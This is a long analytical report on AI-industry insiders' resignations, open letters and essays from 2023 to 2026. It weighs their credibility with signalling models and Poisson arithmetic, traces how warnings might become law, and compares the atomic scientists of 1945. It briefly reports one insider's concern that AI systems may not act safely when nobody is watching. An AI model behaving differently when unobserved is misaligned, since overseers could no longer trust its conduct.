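# Resignations and open letters by AI insiders: their credibility and their effect on policy

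## Who the insiders are and why their warnings are disputed

Since 2023, people who build advanced artificial intelligence have warned the public, through resignations, open letters and testimony, that the technology may be dangerous. David Robinson joined them in early October 2026. He had led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes with each major launch. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he quit, wrote in The Atlantic that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough, and conceded that a resignation like his had become "something of a cliché"; OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

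An insider is a current or former employee or executive of a company that develops AI. Robinson and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, are both insiders. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Many of the warnings concern alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. According to NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit*, Robinson complained that capabilities are advancing faster than the understanding of alignment. He also objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, finding its faults and then strengthening the safeguards, because it means some failures have to happen before anyone fixes them.

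Insiders disagree with one another, so "insiders warn" always means that some insiders are warning of something in particular. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, fits the definition as well as Robinson does, and he considers the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) quotes him as naming centralized control of AI as the biggest danger. Other insiders' objections have little to do with extinction. Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) reported that Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics and hardware at OpenAI, resigned in March 2026 over the company's partnership with the US Department of Defense.

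### Four forms of warning

An open letter to government consists of a request and a list of names. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), for example, is a letter to Washington from staff of competing developers. The signatures on such a letter show lawmakers how senior the worried people are and how many companies they work for. These letters rarely contain new facts, because a thousand people can jointly sign only what they all already accept. The signatures are also usually personal and do not commit any company. A chief executive's essay addressed to Congress is similar, but its single signer can change what the company does.

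A letter to one's own employer asks for a change of practice. In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies to let employees raise concerns without retaliation, which Time covered in *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public* (Burga, 2024). In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) urged staff at Anthropic to reconsider their distrust of competitors. Lawmakers can learn from such letters which problems staff could not fix from inside, and so where a rule might be needed. A private letter is of no use to a legislature unless it surfaces, when it can serve as evidence that managers knew of a problem.

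A public resignation is a departure announced together with a criticism of the employer or the industry. When Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). Ordinary turnover does not count, and the eight other OpenAI researchers Fortune (2024) listed as leaving after Leike, including co-founder John Schulman, were not necessarily protesting. In a cluster of exits in February 2026, two xAI co-founders posted amicable farewells, while other people's parting messages were full of foreboding (Tech Brew, 2026).

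*OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reported Miles Brundage's exit. Brundage wrote that no frontier developer was ready for human-level AI, but he did not present this as a quarrel with OpenAI's leaders. Steven Adler was blunter, describing the race towards such systems as a risky gamble (Fortune, 2025).

A resignation gives lawmakers a potential witness who has seen the work at first hand and no longer depends on the employer for a salary. A non-disparagement agreement, in which a departing employee promises not to criticise the company, can silence that witness. NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* notes that Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign exit terms of this sort. Most resignation statements, however, consist of judgements about culture and speed, which a committee can hardly verify.

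A whistleblower is an insider who discloses documents or specific facts about wrongdoing or danger, rather than only an opinion about risk. Legislators can question the company in writing about a dated incident, demand records of it, and perhaps prohibit such conduct. Disclosure is also the form of warning that most exposes an insider to dismissal, and the company may have a legitimate reason, because a disclosure can reveal trade secrets or security details. According to NDTV, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in 2024 for leaking confidential information, though reports of the circumstances conflict. More recently, it dismissed three researchers for policy violations involving sensitive information, according to Mint. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that at the end of October 2026, twenty House Democrats asked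 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on the company's models until independent oversight exists.

One person can combine several forms of warning. When he resigned, Robinson asked that AI companies draw on safety expertise from other fields and that, before anyone builds much more capable systems, researchers develop new science to ensure those systems make safe choices when nobody is watching.

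### The credibility problem

Insiders know things that outsiders cannot find out. Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches and helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's procedure for assessing dangerous capabilities. Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, says that how well a developer's base models predict text, and how fast they are improving at it, is among the most closely guarded information in the industry. This information is also a rough guide to how quickly capabilities are growing. A legislator who wants to know that can ask few people other than developers' current or recent employees.

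The insiders' warnings raise the question of why they built the technology if it is as dangerous as they claim. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, answered in September 2026 that companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Zarkesh thinks this answer creates a bias. A developer that justifies its speed by distrusting its rivals has a reason to keep distrusting them, because a more charitable view of them would weaken its case for racing.

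Some insiders, including critics of the companies, also own shares in AI firms. Anthropic closed its first day on the stock market, 19 November 2026, at a value of about $1.27 trillion, and most of its staff had just become multimillionaires, according to the AFP report in Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026). Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September before his shares there vested, kept his stake in OpenAI and later pledged the proceeds to AI safety organisations. It is unclear whether such holdings encourage or discourage warnings, which could lower the share price by inviting regulation or raise it by advertising how powerful the product is. On 30 November, when Amodei published an essay calling for government power to halt development and announced a delay to Anthropic's next model, the company's shares were up more than 10 per cent, as The Business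 Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported. But they had fallen the week before, and one day's trading has too many causes to show how the warning affected the price.

Many insiders also belong to a small community. Zarkesh once called Anthropic's culture a "hive mind", according to IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, and he writes that he did not see the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he left. But the biases he describes are about Anthropic's competitors and its own virtue. He does not say that the danger his colleagues see in AI is imaginary.

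Funding also connects the community. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, the charity behind several of the best-known open letters. Shared funding does not guarantee agreement, however. Max Tegmark, another co-founder of the institute, signed a November 2026 statement that called Anthropic reckless, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026).

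The worry also exists outside the companies. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the group AI Impacts, which Nolan cites, the typical respondent put a 5 per cent chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 per cent when asked specifically about losing control of advanced systems. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at above 10 per cent. Although the figures are similar, his estimate is much more alarming because the survey questions had no ten-year limit.

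Critics press three charges.

- Marketing: talk of danger sells, and the signatories of the November statement accuse Anthropic of using a safety image to attract investors, employees and the public, according to ABC Color's *Científicos y juristas advierten que Anthropic no es segura* (2026).
- Regulatory capture, meaning regulation shaped to serve the regulated companies: David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, says that Amodei proposes rules which giants can afford and startups cannot, as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, recounts.
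- Ideology: insiders sincerely hold beliefs that they took over from their circle and not from evidence.

The standard reply is that many warners acted against their own interest, giving up salaries, shares or careers in order to speak.

The fact that some insiders gave up money is stronger evidence against the charge that their warnings are marketing than against the charge that they are ideological, because a person who gives up money for a belief may still be mistaken. It also supports the credibility of departed researchers more than that of chief executives, who have given up much less.

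Critics also claim that some of the public resignations are a coordinated effort to spread distrust of AI and bring in government. The people accused deny it, according to Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*, which draws on Business Insider. Robinson hired a public relations firm to handle the attention, but said the decision to speak was entirely his own. Hiring a publicist is weak evidence of coordination, but it means professional advice may have influenced the timing and wording of a resignation.

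The critics have positions of their own. Sacks serves a president who has signed orders limiting state regulation of AI and prefers voluntary testing. Despite his sharper phrases elsewhere, in May 2025 Sacks called loss of control and mass unemployment legitimate worries, but said Anthropic exaggerated them beyond the evidence. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), which comes from a partisan site, collects these remarks approvingly. The November signatories attack Anthropic from the opposite side, for building self-improving AI at all, and they too accuse it of lobbying for self-serving rules.

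### From warning to law

Between a warning and a law that binds anyone lie five steps.

1. Attention. People hear about the danger, through news coverage, social media or conversation. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, report a surge after Coxon's post, which calls by chief executives for a slowdown then fed.
2. Agenda. Officials come to treat the issue as one that government must act on. Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari cited the warnings of AI companies' own engineers when she demanded regulation in November 2026, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports, though one member's post is a long way from a committee timetable.
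3. Bill text. Someone drafts a law, and the warning shapes what it requires. Amodei's November essay had material for a drafter: compulsory risk assessments, outside evaluators inside the companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to build the next.
4. Passage. Legislators adopt the bill and the president or governor signs it or lets it become law.
5. Enforcement. An agency or a court makes companies comply.

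An effect on one step is not an effect on the next. In the autumn of 2026 attention was plentiful, and eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on slowing AI there were still "no new laws, no real enforcement", in the words of the Axios article that Ya Libnan reposted. The companies had signed an accord at the White House, but a voluntary one. Simple arithmetic shows how much can be lost on the way: if a warning had an even chance of carrying each step once it had carried the one before, it would end in an enforced law about one time in 32. (The even chances are only an illustration. Nobody has measured the real ones.)

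Factors other than warnings affect the outcome at every step. The Business Times attributes the improved prospects of a federal safety law in late 2026 to Democratic victories in the midterm elections and growing public concern, and insiders' warnings can explain at most part of that concern. Amodei's November essay endorsed three bills on chip exports that lawmakers were already negotiating to include in defence legislation, so the essay cannot explain why anyone wrote them. An insider can also bypass the early steps by advising a drafter in private and changing a clause that the public never hears about. Each finding in the following sections therefore comes with the step it concerns.

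### Main letters and resignations, 2015 to December 2026

The table includes any letter that insiders signed, even if most signatories were outsiders. The July 2026 count is the one Stan (2026) gave at the launch in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*.

| Date | Kind | Who and what | Published or reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2015 | Letter | Researchers call for work on robust and beneficial AI | Future of Life Institute |
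| Mar 2023 | Letter | Call for a six-month pause on training the largest models | Future of Life Institute |
| May 2023 | Resignation | Geoffrey Hinton, Google | The New York Times |
| May 2023 | Letter | One-sentence statement on extinction risk | Center for AI Safety |
| Apr 2024 | Resignation | Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | Fortune |
| May 2024 | Resignation | Gretchen Krueger, OpenAI | NDTV |
| May 2024 | Resignation | Jan Leike, OpenAI | Goldman and Kahn |
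| Jun 2024 | Letter | OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff, to AI companies | Burga |
| Sep 2024 | Letter | AI company staff support California's bill SB 1047 | The signatories |
| Oct 2024 | Resignation | Miles Brundage, OpenAI | Meyer |
| Jan 2025 | Resignation | Steven Adler, OpenAI | Fortune |
| Oct 2025 | Letter | Call to prohibit superintelligence for now | Future of Life Institute |
| Feb 2026 | Resignation | Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | NDTV |
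| Feb 2026 | Resignation | Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI | Tech Brew |
| Mar 2026 | Resignation | Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI | Michigan Public |
| Jul 2026 | Letter | *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,134 signatories | Stan |
| Sep 2026 | Resignation | Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | Nolan |
| Sep 2026 | Essay | Dario Amodei, Anthropic, on pacing AI | Ya Libnan |
| Oct 2026 | Resignation | David Robinson, OpenAI | Mint |
| Nov 2026 | Letter | Statement against Anthropic, at least 80 signatories | The National |
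| Nov 2026 | Letter | Shaya Zarkesh, to former Anthropic colleagues | Zarkesh |
| Nov 2026 | Essays | Amodei; Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI | The Business Times |

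## When an insider's warning should persuade a lawmaker

A lawmaker usually cannot check an insider's warning, but she can ask whether the insider would have given the same warning if there were no danger. If so, she has learned nothing from it. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly in the cases of job applicants and paid advisers, and their models give fairly exact conditions under which a statement should be believed.

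### Talk that costs nothing

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making and that the listener cannot verify. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled an adviser who knows something a decision-maker does not and who wants a somewhat different decision. In equilibrium, where each side correctly anticipates the other, the adviser divides the range of possibilities into intervals and reveals only which one contains the truth. The closer the two sides' preferences, the more informative his advice can be.

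A small invented example shows why. Suppose the danger from AI lies anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability, and a lawmaker wants the strictness of her rules to match it. A chief executive knows the true figure but wants rules 0.1 stricter than the danger warrants, perhaps because they would burden smaller rivals. If she believed any number he named, he would always add 0.1, so she cannot take his numbers at face value. Two words, "low" and "high", can still work if they meet at the right border, c. When he says "low" she sets the rules at c/2, the middle of the lower interval, and when he says "high" she sets them at (1 + c)/2. He will use the words honestly only if, with the danger exactly at c, he does not care which of the two responses he gets. His preferred strictness, c + 0.1, must then lie halfway between them:

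c + 0.1 = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2], which gives c = 0.3.

"High" therefore means anything above 0.3, and the lawmaker responds with rules of 0.65. For a bias of b the border is 0.5 − 2b, so at a bias of 0.25 the lower interval disappears and the insider says "high" whatever he knows. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2006) state more generally that cheap talk about a single quantity is possible only if the expert's incentive to exaggerate is not too large.

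Now suppose the executive wants rules 0.1 laxer than the danger warrants. The border moves to 0.7, and "high" means 0.85 on average. "High" is therefore stronger evidence when it comes from someone reluctant to say it. Much of the quarrel over chief executives' warnings is about whether b is positive or negative. David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture implies that Dario Amodei's b is positive. If strict rules would mainly cost Anthropic sales, his b is negative and his warnings deserve more weight.

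Krishna and Morgan (1999), in *A Model of Expertise*, found that a single biased expert withholds substantial information from the person he advises. The natural remedy is to hear an expert with the opposite bias as well, and to watch for concessions. Sacks's remark in May 2025 that loss of control was a legitimate worry should persuade a lawmaker more than the same remark from Amodei, because from Sacks it was a concession.

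Even a well-intentioned expert can have trouble being believed. Colo and Pommey (2026) modelled an expert who cares only about total welfare and who warns a group about damage its members jointly cause, with climate change as the main application. In their model, warnings to large groups usually fail to convey information. A likely reason is that each polluter suffers only a small part of the damage he does, so even a well-informed one would cut back less than the expert wants, which gives the expert a motive to exaggerate and the polluter a motive to discount the warning. AI developers in a race resemble the polluters, so a letter that asks each of them to slow down faces the same obstacle. A legislature that can bind all of them at once has less reason to discount the warning, unless it worries about developers abroad, whom it cannot bind.

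### What a sacrifice proves

A costly signal is more believable than cheap talk because sending it requires a sacrifice that a liar would not make. The idea comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), which explains how an employer can tell productive applicants from unproductive ones. In Spence's example, weaker applicants are worth 1 to the employer and stronger ones 2. Education level y costs the weaker group y and the stronger group y/2, in effort as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches some threshold and 1 to everyone else. Reaching the threshold raises an applicant's wage by 1, which is worthwhile for weaker applicants only if the threshold is below 1, but for stronger applicants as long as it is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups perfectly. If education cost both groups the same, everyone would make the same choice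 and the employer would learn nothing from it.

The same reasoning applies to a resignation, again with invented figures. Suppose a researcher who resigns in public loses $2 million in shares. If she believes the danger is real, warning people and leaving the work might be worth $3 million to her. A colleague who doesn't believe it, but wants attention and a book contract, might expect to gain $1 million. Only the believer would resign. If the shares were worth $500,000, both would resign, and the lawmaker couldn't tell them apart.

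Spence adds that education may signal fitness for one kind of job but not another, because it can be easier for people with one ability and no easier for people with a second. Giving up shares is likewise easier for insiders who sincerely believe their warning, whether or not the warning is accurate, so the sacrifice does little to answer the charge of ideology. After Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, the advocacy group Center for AI Policy asked in *OpenAI Safety Team's Departure is a Fire Alarm* (2024) why senior safety staff would give up salaries and risk their equity if their concern were a ruse. It concluded that the responsible thing was to believe Leike that advanced AI is extremely dangerous, but that conclusion does not follow from his sincerity.

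A lawmaker also gets slower feedback than Spence's employer, who finds out after hiring whether the educated applicants were better and revises his beliefs if they were not. She may wait decades to learn whether a warning about catastrophe was right, so she could go on trusting the wrong kind of signal in the meantime.

### Three speakers

A resigner who gives up equity sends the clearest signal. Daniel Kokotajlo risked his when he refused OpenAI's exit terms. The strength of the signal depends on the loss the person expected when deciding, minus what they gain by leaving, even if the company later relents. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, classifies costly signals in AI by how the sender pays for them, and calls a cost reducible if the sender pays it up front but can recover it over time. A researcher who leaves for a better-paid job at a rival has paid a reducible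 cost at most. In Jacob Coxon's case, a lawmaker would have to weigh the Anthropic shares he gave up against the OpenAI stake he kept, and account for his pledge to give the proceeds away.

An employee who signs a letter and keeps the job risks much less than one who resigns. Signing may annoy a manager or lose the employee a promotion, but *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatories, and an employer can hardly punish a thousand people. If the chief executive has publicly asked for the same thing, signing may even help a career. A signature is therefore weak evidence of conviction, and the number of names is hard to interpret without knowing how many people had the chance to sign and declined. The range of employers represented is more useful, because staff of competing companies do not all gain from the same rule, so their agreement is harder to explain by commercial interest.

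A chief executive who asks for rules gives up nothing by asking, and he may not lose much by getting them if they bind his competitors equally. But unlike most insiders who resign, an executive who testifies every year can build a reputation for accuracy, because lawmakers can compare this year's claims with last year's. Spence observed that people who appear in a market repeatedly can invest in such a reputation, while those who appear once need some other way to be believed.

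He can also back his words with actions that carry a cost. CSET describes "tying hands", meaning public commitments that are embarrassing to break, and instalment costs, which the sender keeps bearing over time, as with sustained verification of AI systems. Amodei's November 2026 essay proposed making it compulsory to have outside evaluators within the company. This would be an instalment cost if Anthropic kept admitting them when it had something to hide. His delay of Anthropic's next model could also be a sacrifice, but only if the model was otherwise ready, since a company already running late could announce the same delay without giving anything up.

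### What the number of resignations is worth

A lawmaker who hears of several resignations in a year may wonder whether that is a lot. Nobody has measured how often AI researchers resign publicly, so the rates in this example are invented. Suppose AI companies employ 5,000 researchers. If there is no hidden danger, 0.1 per cent of them resign publicly each year, for ordinary reasons such as principle, temperament and bad management. If there is a hidden danger, 0.3 per cent do. A lawmaker should then expect 5 public resignations a year without a hidden danger and 15 with one.

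If the researchers decide independently, the Poisson formula gives the chance of exactly k resignations when the expected number is λ:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

To compare the two hypotheses, divide the chance of k resignations with danger by the chance without it. The k! cancels, and

P(k if danger) / P(k if no danger) = e^(−10) × 3^k.

The factor e^(−10) is about 0.0000454. Each additional resignation triples the odds of danger, but those odds start very low because a year with few resignations is evidence against danger.

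| Public resignations in the year | Chance if no danger | Chance if danger | What the count favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 99.3% | over 99.99% | Neither |
| Exactly 5 | 17.5% | 0.19% | No danger, by about 90 to 1 |
| Exactly 9 | 3.6% | 3.2% | No danger, by about 1.1 to 1 |
| Exactly 15 | 0.016% | 10.2% | Danger, by about 650 to 1 |

News that somebody has resigned is therefore almost useless as evidence, since somebody almost certainly would have resigned whether or not the danger was real. The total number of resignations is much more informative. After fifteen, a lawmaker who had thought the danger 1 per cent likely would have to put it at about 87 per cent.

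Odds of 650 to 1 are far too high, however, chiefly because researchers do not decide independently. One resignation prompts others by showing colleagues that they could cope with leaving and by leading journalists to contact them. Suppose each independent decision to leave leads four other people to resign. Fifteen resignations then amount to three independent decisions. If we expect one such decision without danger and three with it, the odds in favour of danger fall to e^(−2) × 3³, or 3.7 to 1. Five resignations amount to one independent decision, and the odds are then only 2.5 to 1 in favour of no danger.

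Extra signatures on a letter add less evidence when the signatories share information. A thousand employees might sign after seeing the same alarming result from an internal test. If such a test gives that result 80 per cent of the time when there is a danger and 20 per cent when there is not, the result favours danger by 4 to 1. The letter can be no stronger evidence than that, whether it has ten names or a thousand. Signatories also tend to talk to one another before they sign. Pooling what they know may improve the group's judgement, but a reader can't tell how many of them would have reached it alone.

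People who already worry about AI choose safety teams, and they are more likely than other engineers to resign over it whatever the tests show. If their presence raises the resignation rate in the absence of danger to 0.2 per cent, the expected number becomes 10, and fifteen resignations are only about three times as likely if there is danger as if there is none. The lawmaker's conclusion therefore depends heavily on a base rate that she does not know. It would help her to learn how many safety staff there are, how many left quietly, and what those who left publicly objected to. Caitlin Kalinowski, for instance, objected to a Pentagon partnership, so her resignation should not be counted among those over loss of control.

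The count is still useful. Odds of 3 to 1 are a reason to hold a hearing, particularly when the possible harm is serious and a hearing would take little time or money.

### Why documents are different

Theorists distinguish evidence that a listener can check from cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces games of "verifiable disclosure", in which speakers can withhold information but cannot lie, to work by Grossman and by Milgrom in 1981. Leaking a dated incident log or the results of a safety test comes close to this. Once a committee has confirmed that a log is genuine, the leaker's motives have no bearing on whether the incident happened. Those motives still affect which log the person leaked, but the committee can address this by demanding the others.

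When speakers cannot lie, a lawmaker can also learn from their silence. A company with an excellent test result has reason to show it. If it shows nothing, the lawmaker infers that the result was less than excellent, so a company with a merely good result does better to show that too, and so on down the scale until only the worst results stay hidden. This inference fails if the lawmaker does not know that the test took place, or if the company has an innocent reason for secrecy, such as protecting a trade secret. Likewise, if a former employee is bound by a non-disparagement agreement, a lawmaker can infer nothing from his silence about what he saw.

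The same statement often contains both opinions and checkable facts. Leike's remark about safety culture and shiny products was an opinion. According to the Center for AI Policy, he also said he had struggled to get enough computing power to test products for safety. A committee could have checked this by asking OpenAI for its records of how it allocated computing power.

### Why a convincing warning may still change nothing

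A lawmaker may believe a warning and do nothing, because she has many other problems to deal with. Agenda setting is the second of the five steps from warning to law, and the most influential account of it is John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, summarises Kingdon as describing three separate streams of activity: problems, policies and politics. The policy stream consists of worked-out proposals, and the strongest are technically viable and easy to implement, according to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026). The politics stream consists of elections, lobbying and shifts in the public mood. An issue gets its chance when the three streams come together in a brief "policy window".

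Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that many windows for policy change open, but most close before anyone uses them, because attention moves to another problem before anyone has solved the previous one. The Commons Library, a resource site for campaigners, therefore advises advocates to have a proposal ready in advance. It also claims that research which only defines a problem is less likely to succeed than a package of problem, proposal and politics.

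If Kingdon is right, the timing and drafting of an insider's warning matter more than its publicity. A resignation belongs to the problem stream, so even a famous one should fade within weeks unless somebody already has a bill to attach it to. A modest letter that arrives during a committee's deliberations, with suggested wording, should do more. A change in the politics stream, such as the Democratic victories in the November 2026 midterms, should also make old warnings more effective, even if nobody repeats them.

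Thomas Birkland studies the shocks that open policy windows. He defines a focusing event strictly, as one that is sudden and rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to the public and officials at the same time. *Disaster Politics and Agenda Setting* (Mowl, 2005) lists these criteria. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most such events change which issues dominate the agenda in their field. Interest groups then often try to expand or contain the issue. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* adds that the effect varies by period and policy field.

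A resignation is sudden but hurts nobody. Kingdon might still have counted it as a focusing event, because his definition included powerful symbols, but Birkland argued in a 2018 workshop paper that this definition was too broad. If a focusing event must involve harm, insiders' warnings should have their greatest effect around a visible accident, when an insider can explain what went wrong and whether it could happen again. Developers can also be expected to try hardest to contain the issue then, for example by describing the accident as a fault they have already fixed.

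The third body of work explains why the usual result is no law. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues through Washington and found that the status quo usually survived, even against well-funded opponents. When policy did change, the change tended to be large. Reformers must win at every stage, so defenders of existing policy can stop a change by blocking it at whichever stage is easiest.

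Two predictions follow for insiders. First, most of their warnings, even those that convince lawmakers, will lead to no legislation, so the lack of a law is poor evidence that nobody listened. Second, insiders will do better when they defend existing law than when they ask for new law. The obvious test is preemption, a federal law's power to override state laws on the same subject. An insider who urges Congress not to override a state's AI safety law is defending existing law.

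### How to tell whether a warning caused a law

When a law follows a warning, the warning may have played no part in it. Process tracing tests a causal claim about a single case by examining the order of events, the documents and the rival explanations. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) recommends starting from a timeline and then applying four tests. A true explanation has to pass a hoop test, so failing rules an explanation out, while passing only keeps it possible. Passing a smoking-gun test nearly proves an explanation, and failing weakens it only a little. A straw-in-the-wind test makes an explanation slightly more or less likely. A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the rest, but is rare in social science.

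In a 2019 addendum, Collier recommends newer work that treats these categories as matters of degree and uses the same kind of odds as the resignation example. The probabilities below are also invented.

| Test | Evidence | Chance of finding it if the warning mattered | Chance if it did not | If found | If absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | The warning came before the clause | 99% | 50% | 2 to 1 for | 50 to 1 against |
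| Smoking gun | The drafter's notes credit the warning | 20% | 1% | 20 to 1 for | 1.2 to 1 against |
| Straw in the wind | The sponsor quotes the warning afterwards | 60% | 40% | 1.5 to 1 for | 1.5 to 1 against |

The order of events is the easiest thing to check, and it rules out many claims. For example, Amodei's November 2026 essay could not have given rise to the chip-export bills it endorsed, because the bills already existed. The essay could still have helped them pass, but that is a separate claim with a different timeline to check.

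Textual borrowing, where a bill repeats a warning's wording, can be weak evidence of the warning's influence (a "straw in the wind") or strong evidence (a "smoking gun"), depending on how distinctive the wording is. Collier illustrates this with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a dead horse trainer has a surgical knife on him. The knife proves that he meant to harm the horse if such knives are extremely unusual, but it might be a coincidence if they are only somewhat unusual. A bill that required "risk assessments" could have taken the phrase from almost anywhere. A bill that made developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one would point strongly to Amodei's essay, unless both had copied an earlier proposal. Mahoney warns that hoop and smoking-gun tests become straws in the wind whenever there is real doubt about what the evidence means.

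Lawmakers' statements deserve as much suspicion as insiders' statements. A sponsor who has already decided to introduce a bill will quote whichever engineers support it, because quoting them is easy and makes her look well informed. Congresswoman Ansari's citation of AI companies' engineers shows that she found their warnings useful, but not whether she would have demanded regulation without them. An email written during drafting is better evidence of a warning's influence, and so is a lawmaker's admission that a warning changed her vote when she would have preferred to claim the idea as her own.

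The researcher still has to consider rival causes, such as an election, an accident, a lobbying campaign or another state's law. Holmes solves his case by eliminating the other suspects until only the horse remains, which works because his list is short and the explanations exclude one another. Causes of legislation seldom exclude one another, so Collier's addendum cites work by Sherry Zaks on rival explanations that can be true together. For example, an election may have supplied the votes for a law while a warning supplied one of its clauses. The researcher therefore has to ask, for each step between warning and law, what would have happened if the insider had kept quiet. For most bills, the surviving documents will support only a rough answer.

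## Warnings by scientists and employees in other fields

Most of the documents that would show how officials handled warnings about AI are still private. For older warnings, historians can often see what officials received, when, and what they had already decided. The atomic scientists are the most instructive case, because largely the same group failed to influence the use of the bomb in the summer of 1945 and then, within a year, helped defeat one bill and pass another.

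### The bomb and its control, 1945–46

In June 1945, seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb, sent the government a report on how the bomb should be used. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that secrecy would protect the United States for a few years at most, because physicists everywhere knew the basic science. The scientists wanted the government to demonstrate the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island, and to use it on Japan afterwards only with international and public approval.

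In the Franck Report of June 1945, Manhattan Project scientists argued that a surprise atomic attack on Japan would be a mistake whether or not international control of nuclear weapons was possible. If control was possible, a surprise attack would destroy the trust it required. If it was impossible, an arms race would begin the morning after the United States revealed the bomb, so the country should delay revealing it and build up its lead. The scientists guessed that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

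The report came too late to affect the recommendation of the Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017), the committee had recommended on 1 June that the bomb be used without warning, ten days before the scientists finished writing. When James Franck took the report to Washington, an aide told him, falsely, that Stimson was away. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, attached a note complaining that the scientists had ignored the lives the bomb might save. The Nuclear Museum is unsure whether Stimson ever saw the report, but according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb’s power* (2016), he responded to it by asking his Scientific Panel for its view.

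That panel consisted of Compton and three other insiders: Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer. Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945), in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They also wrote that scientists had no special competence in political and military problems. The Interim Committee sided with them on 21 June, according to OSTI, the US government's office for scientific and technical information. An official who wanted to use the bomb could therefore do so on the advice of some of the people who had built it.

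On 17 July 1945, the day after the first nuclear test, Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues tried again. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. On 26 July the Allies publicly called on Japan to surrender, though they left the emperor's future unclear, and Japan refused. The petition apparently did not influence this call. According to the Nuclear Museum, neither Truman nor Stimson saw the petition before Hiroshima, and a Department of Energy history of the Manhattan Project recounts that Stimson had been urging an early warning for reasons of his own.

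Officials later listed the petition's signers as "Important" or "Not Important" and often recorded when each signer had left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the documents, infers that the purpose was retaliation.

The scientists had much more success that autumn. On 3 October 1945 Truman urged Congress to pass the May-Johnson bill, which would have allowed the armed forces a large role in a new atomic energy commission. Anyone who broke its secrecy rules would have faced up to ten years in prison and a heavy fine. The Department of Energy history gives the fine as $100,000, while *December 1945* (Garisto, 2021) gives it as $10,000. The House committee allowed one day of hearings, with witnesses close to the War Department. Szilard and others protested and won a second day on 18 October.

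By the end of October, scientists at the project's four largest sites had arranged for delegates to meet senators in Washington three times a week, according to Garisto. The scientists founded a federation with a small office and one secretary. They also gained allies that represented many more voters, including the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Senator Arthur Vandenberg delayed the bill with a parliamentary manoeuvre, and Truman withdrew his support for it before the end of November.

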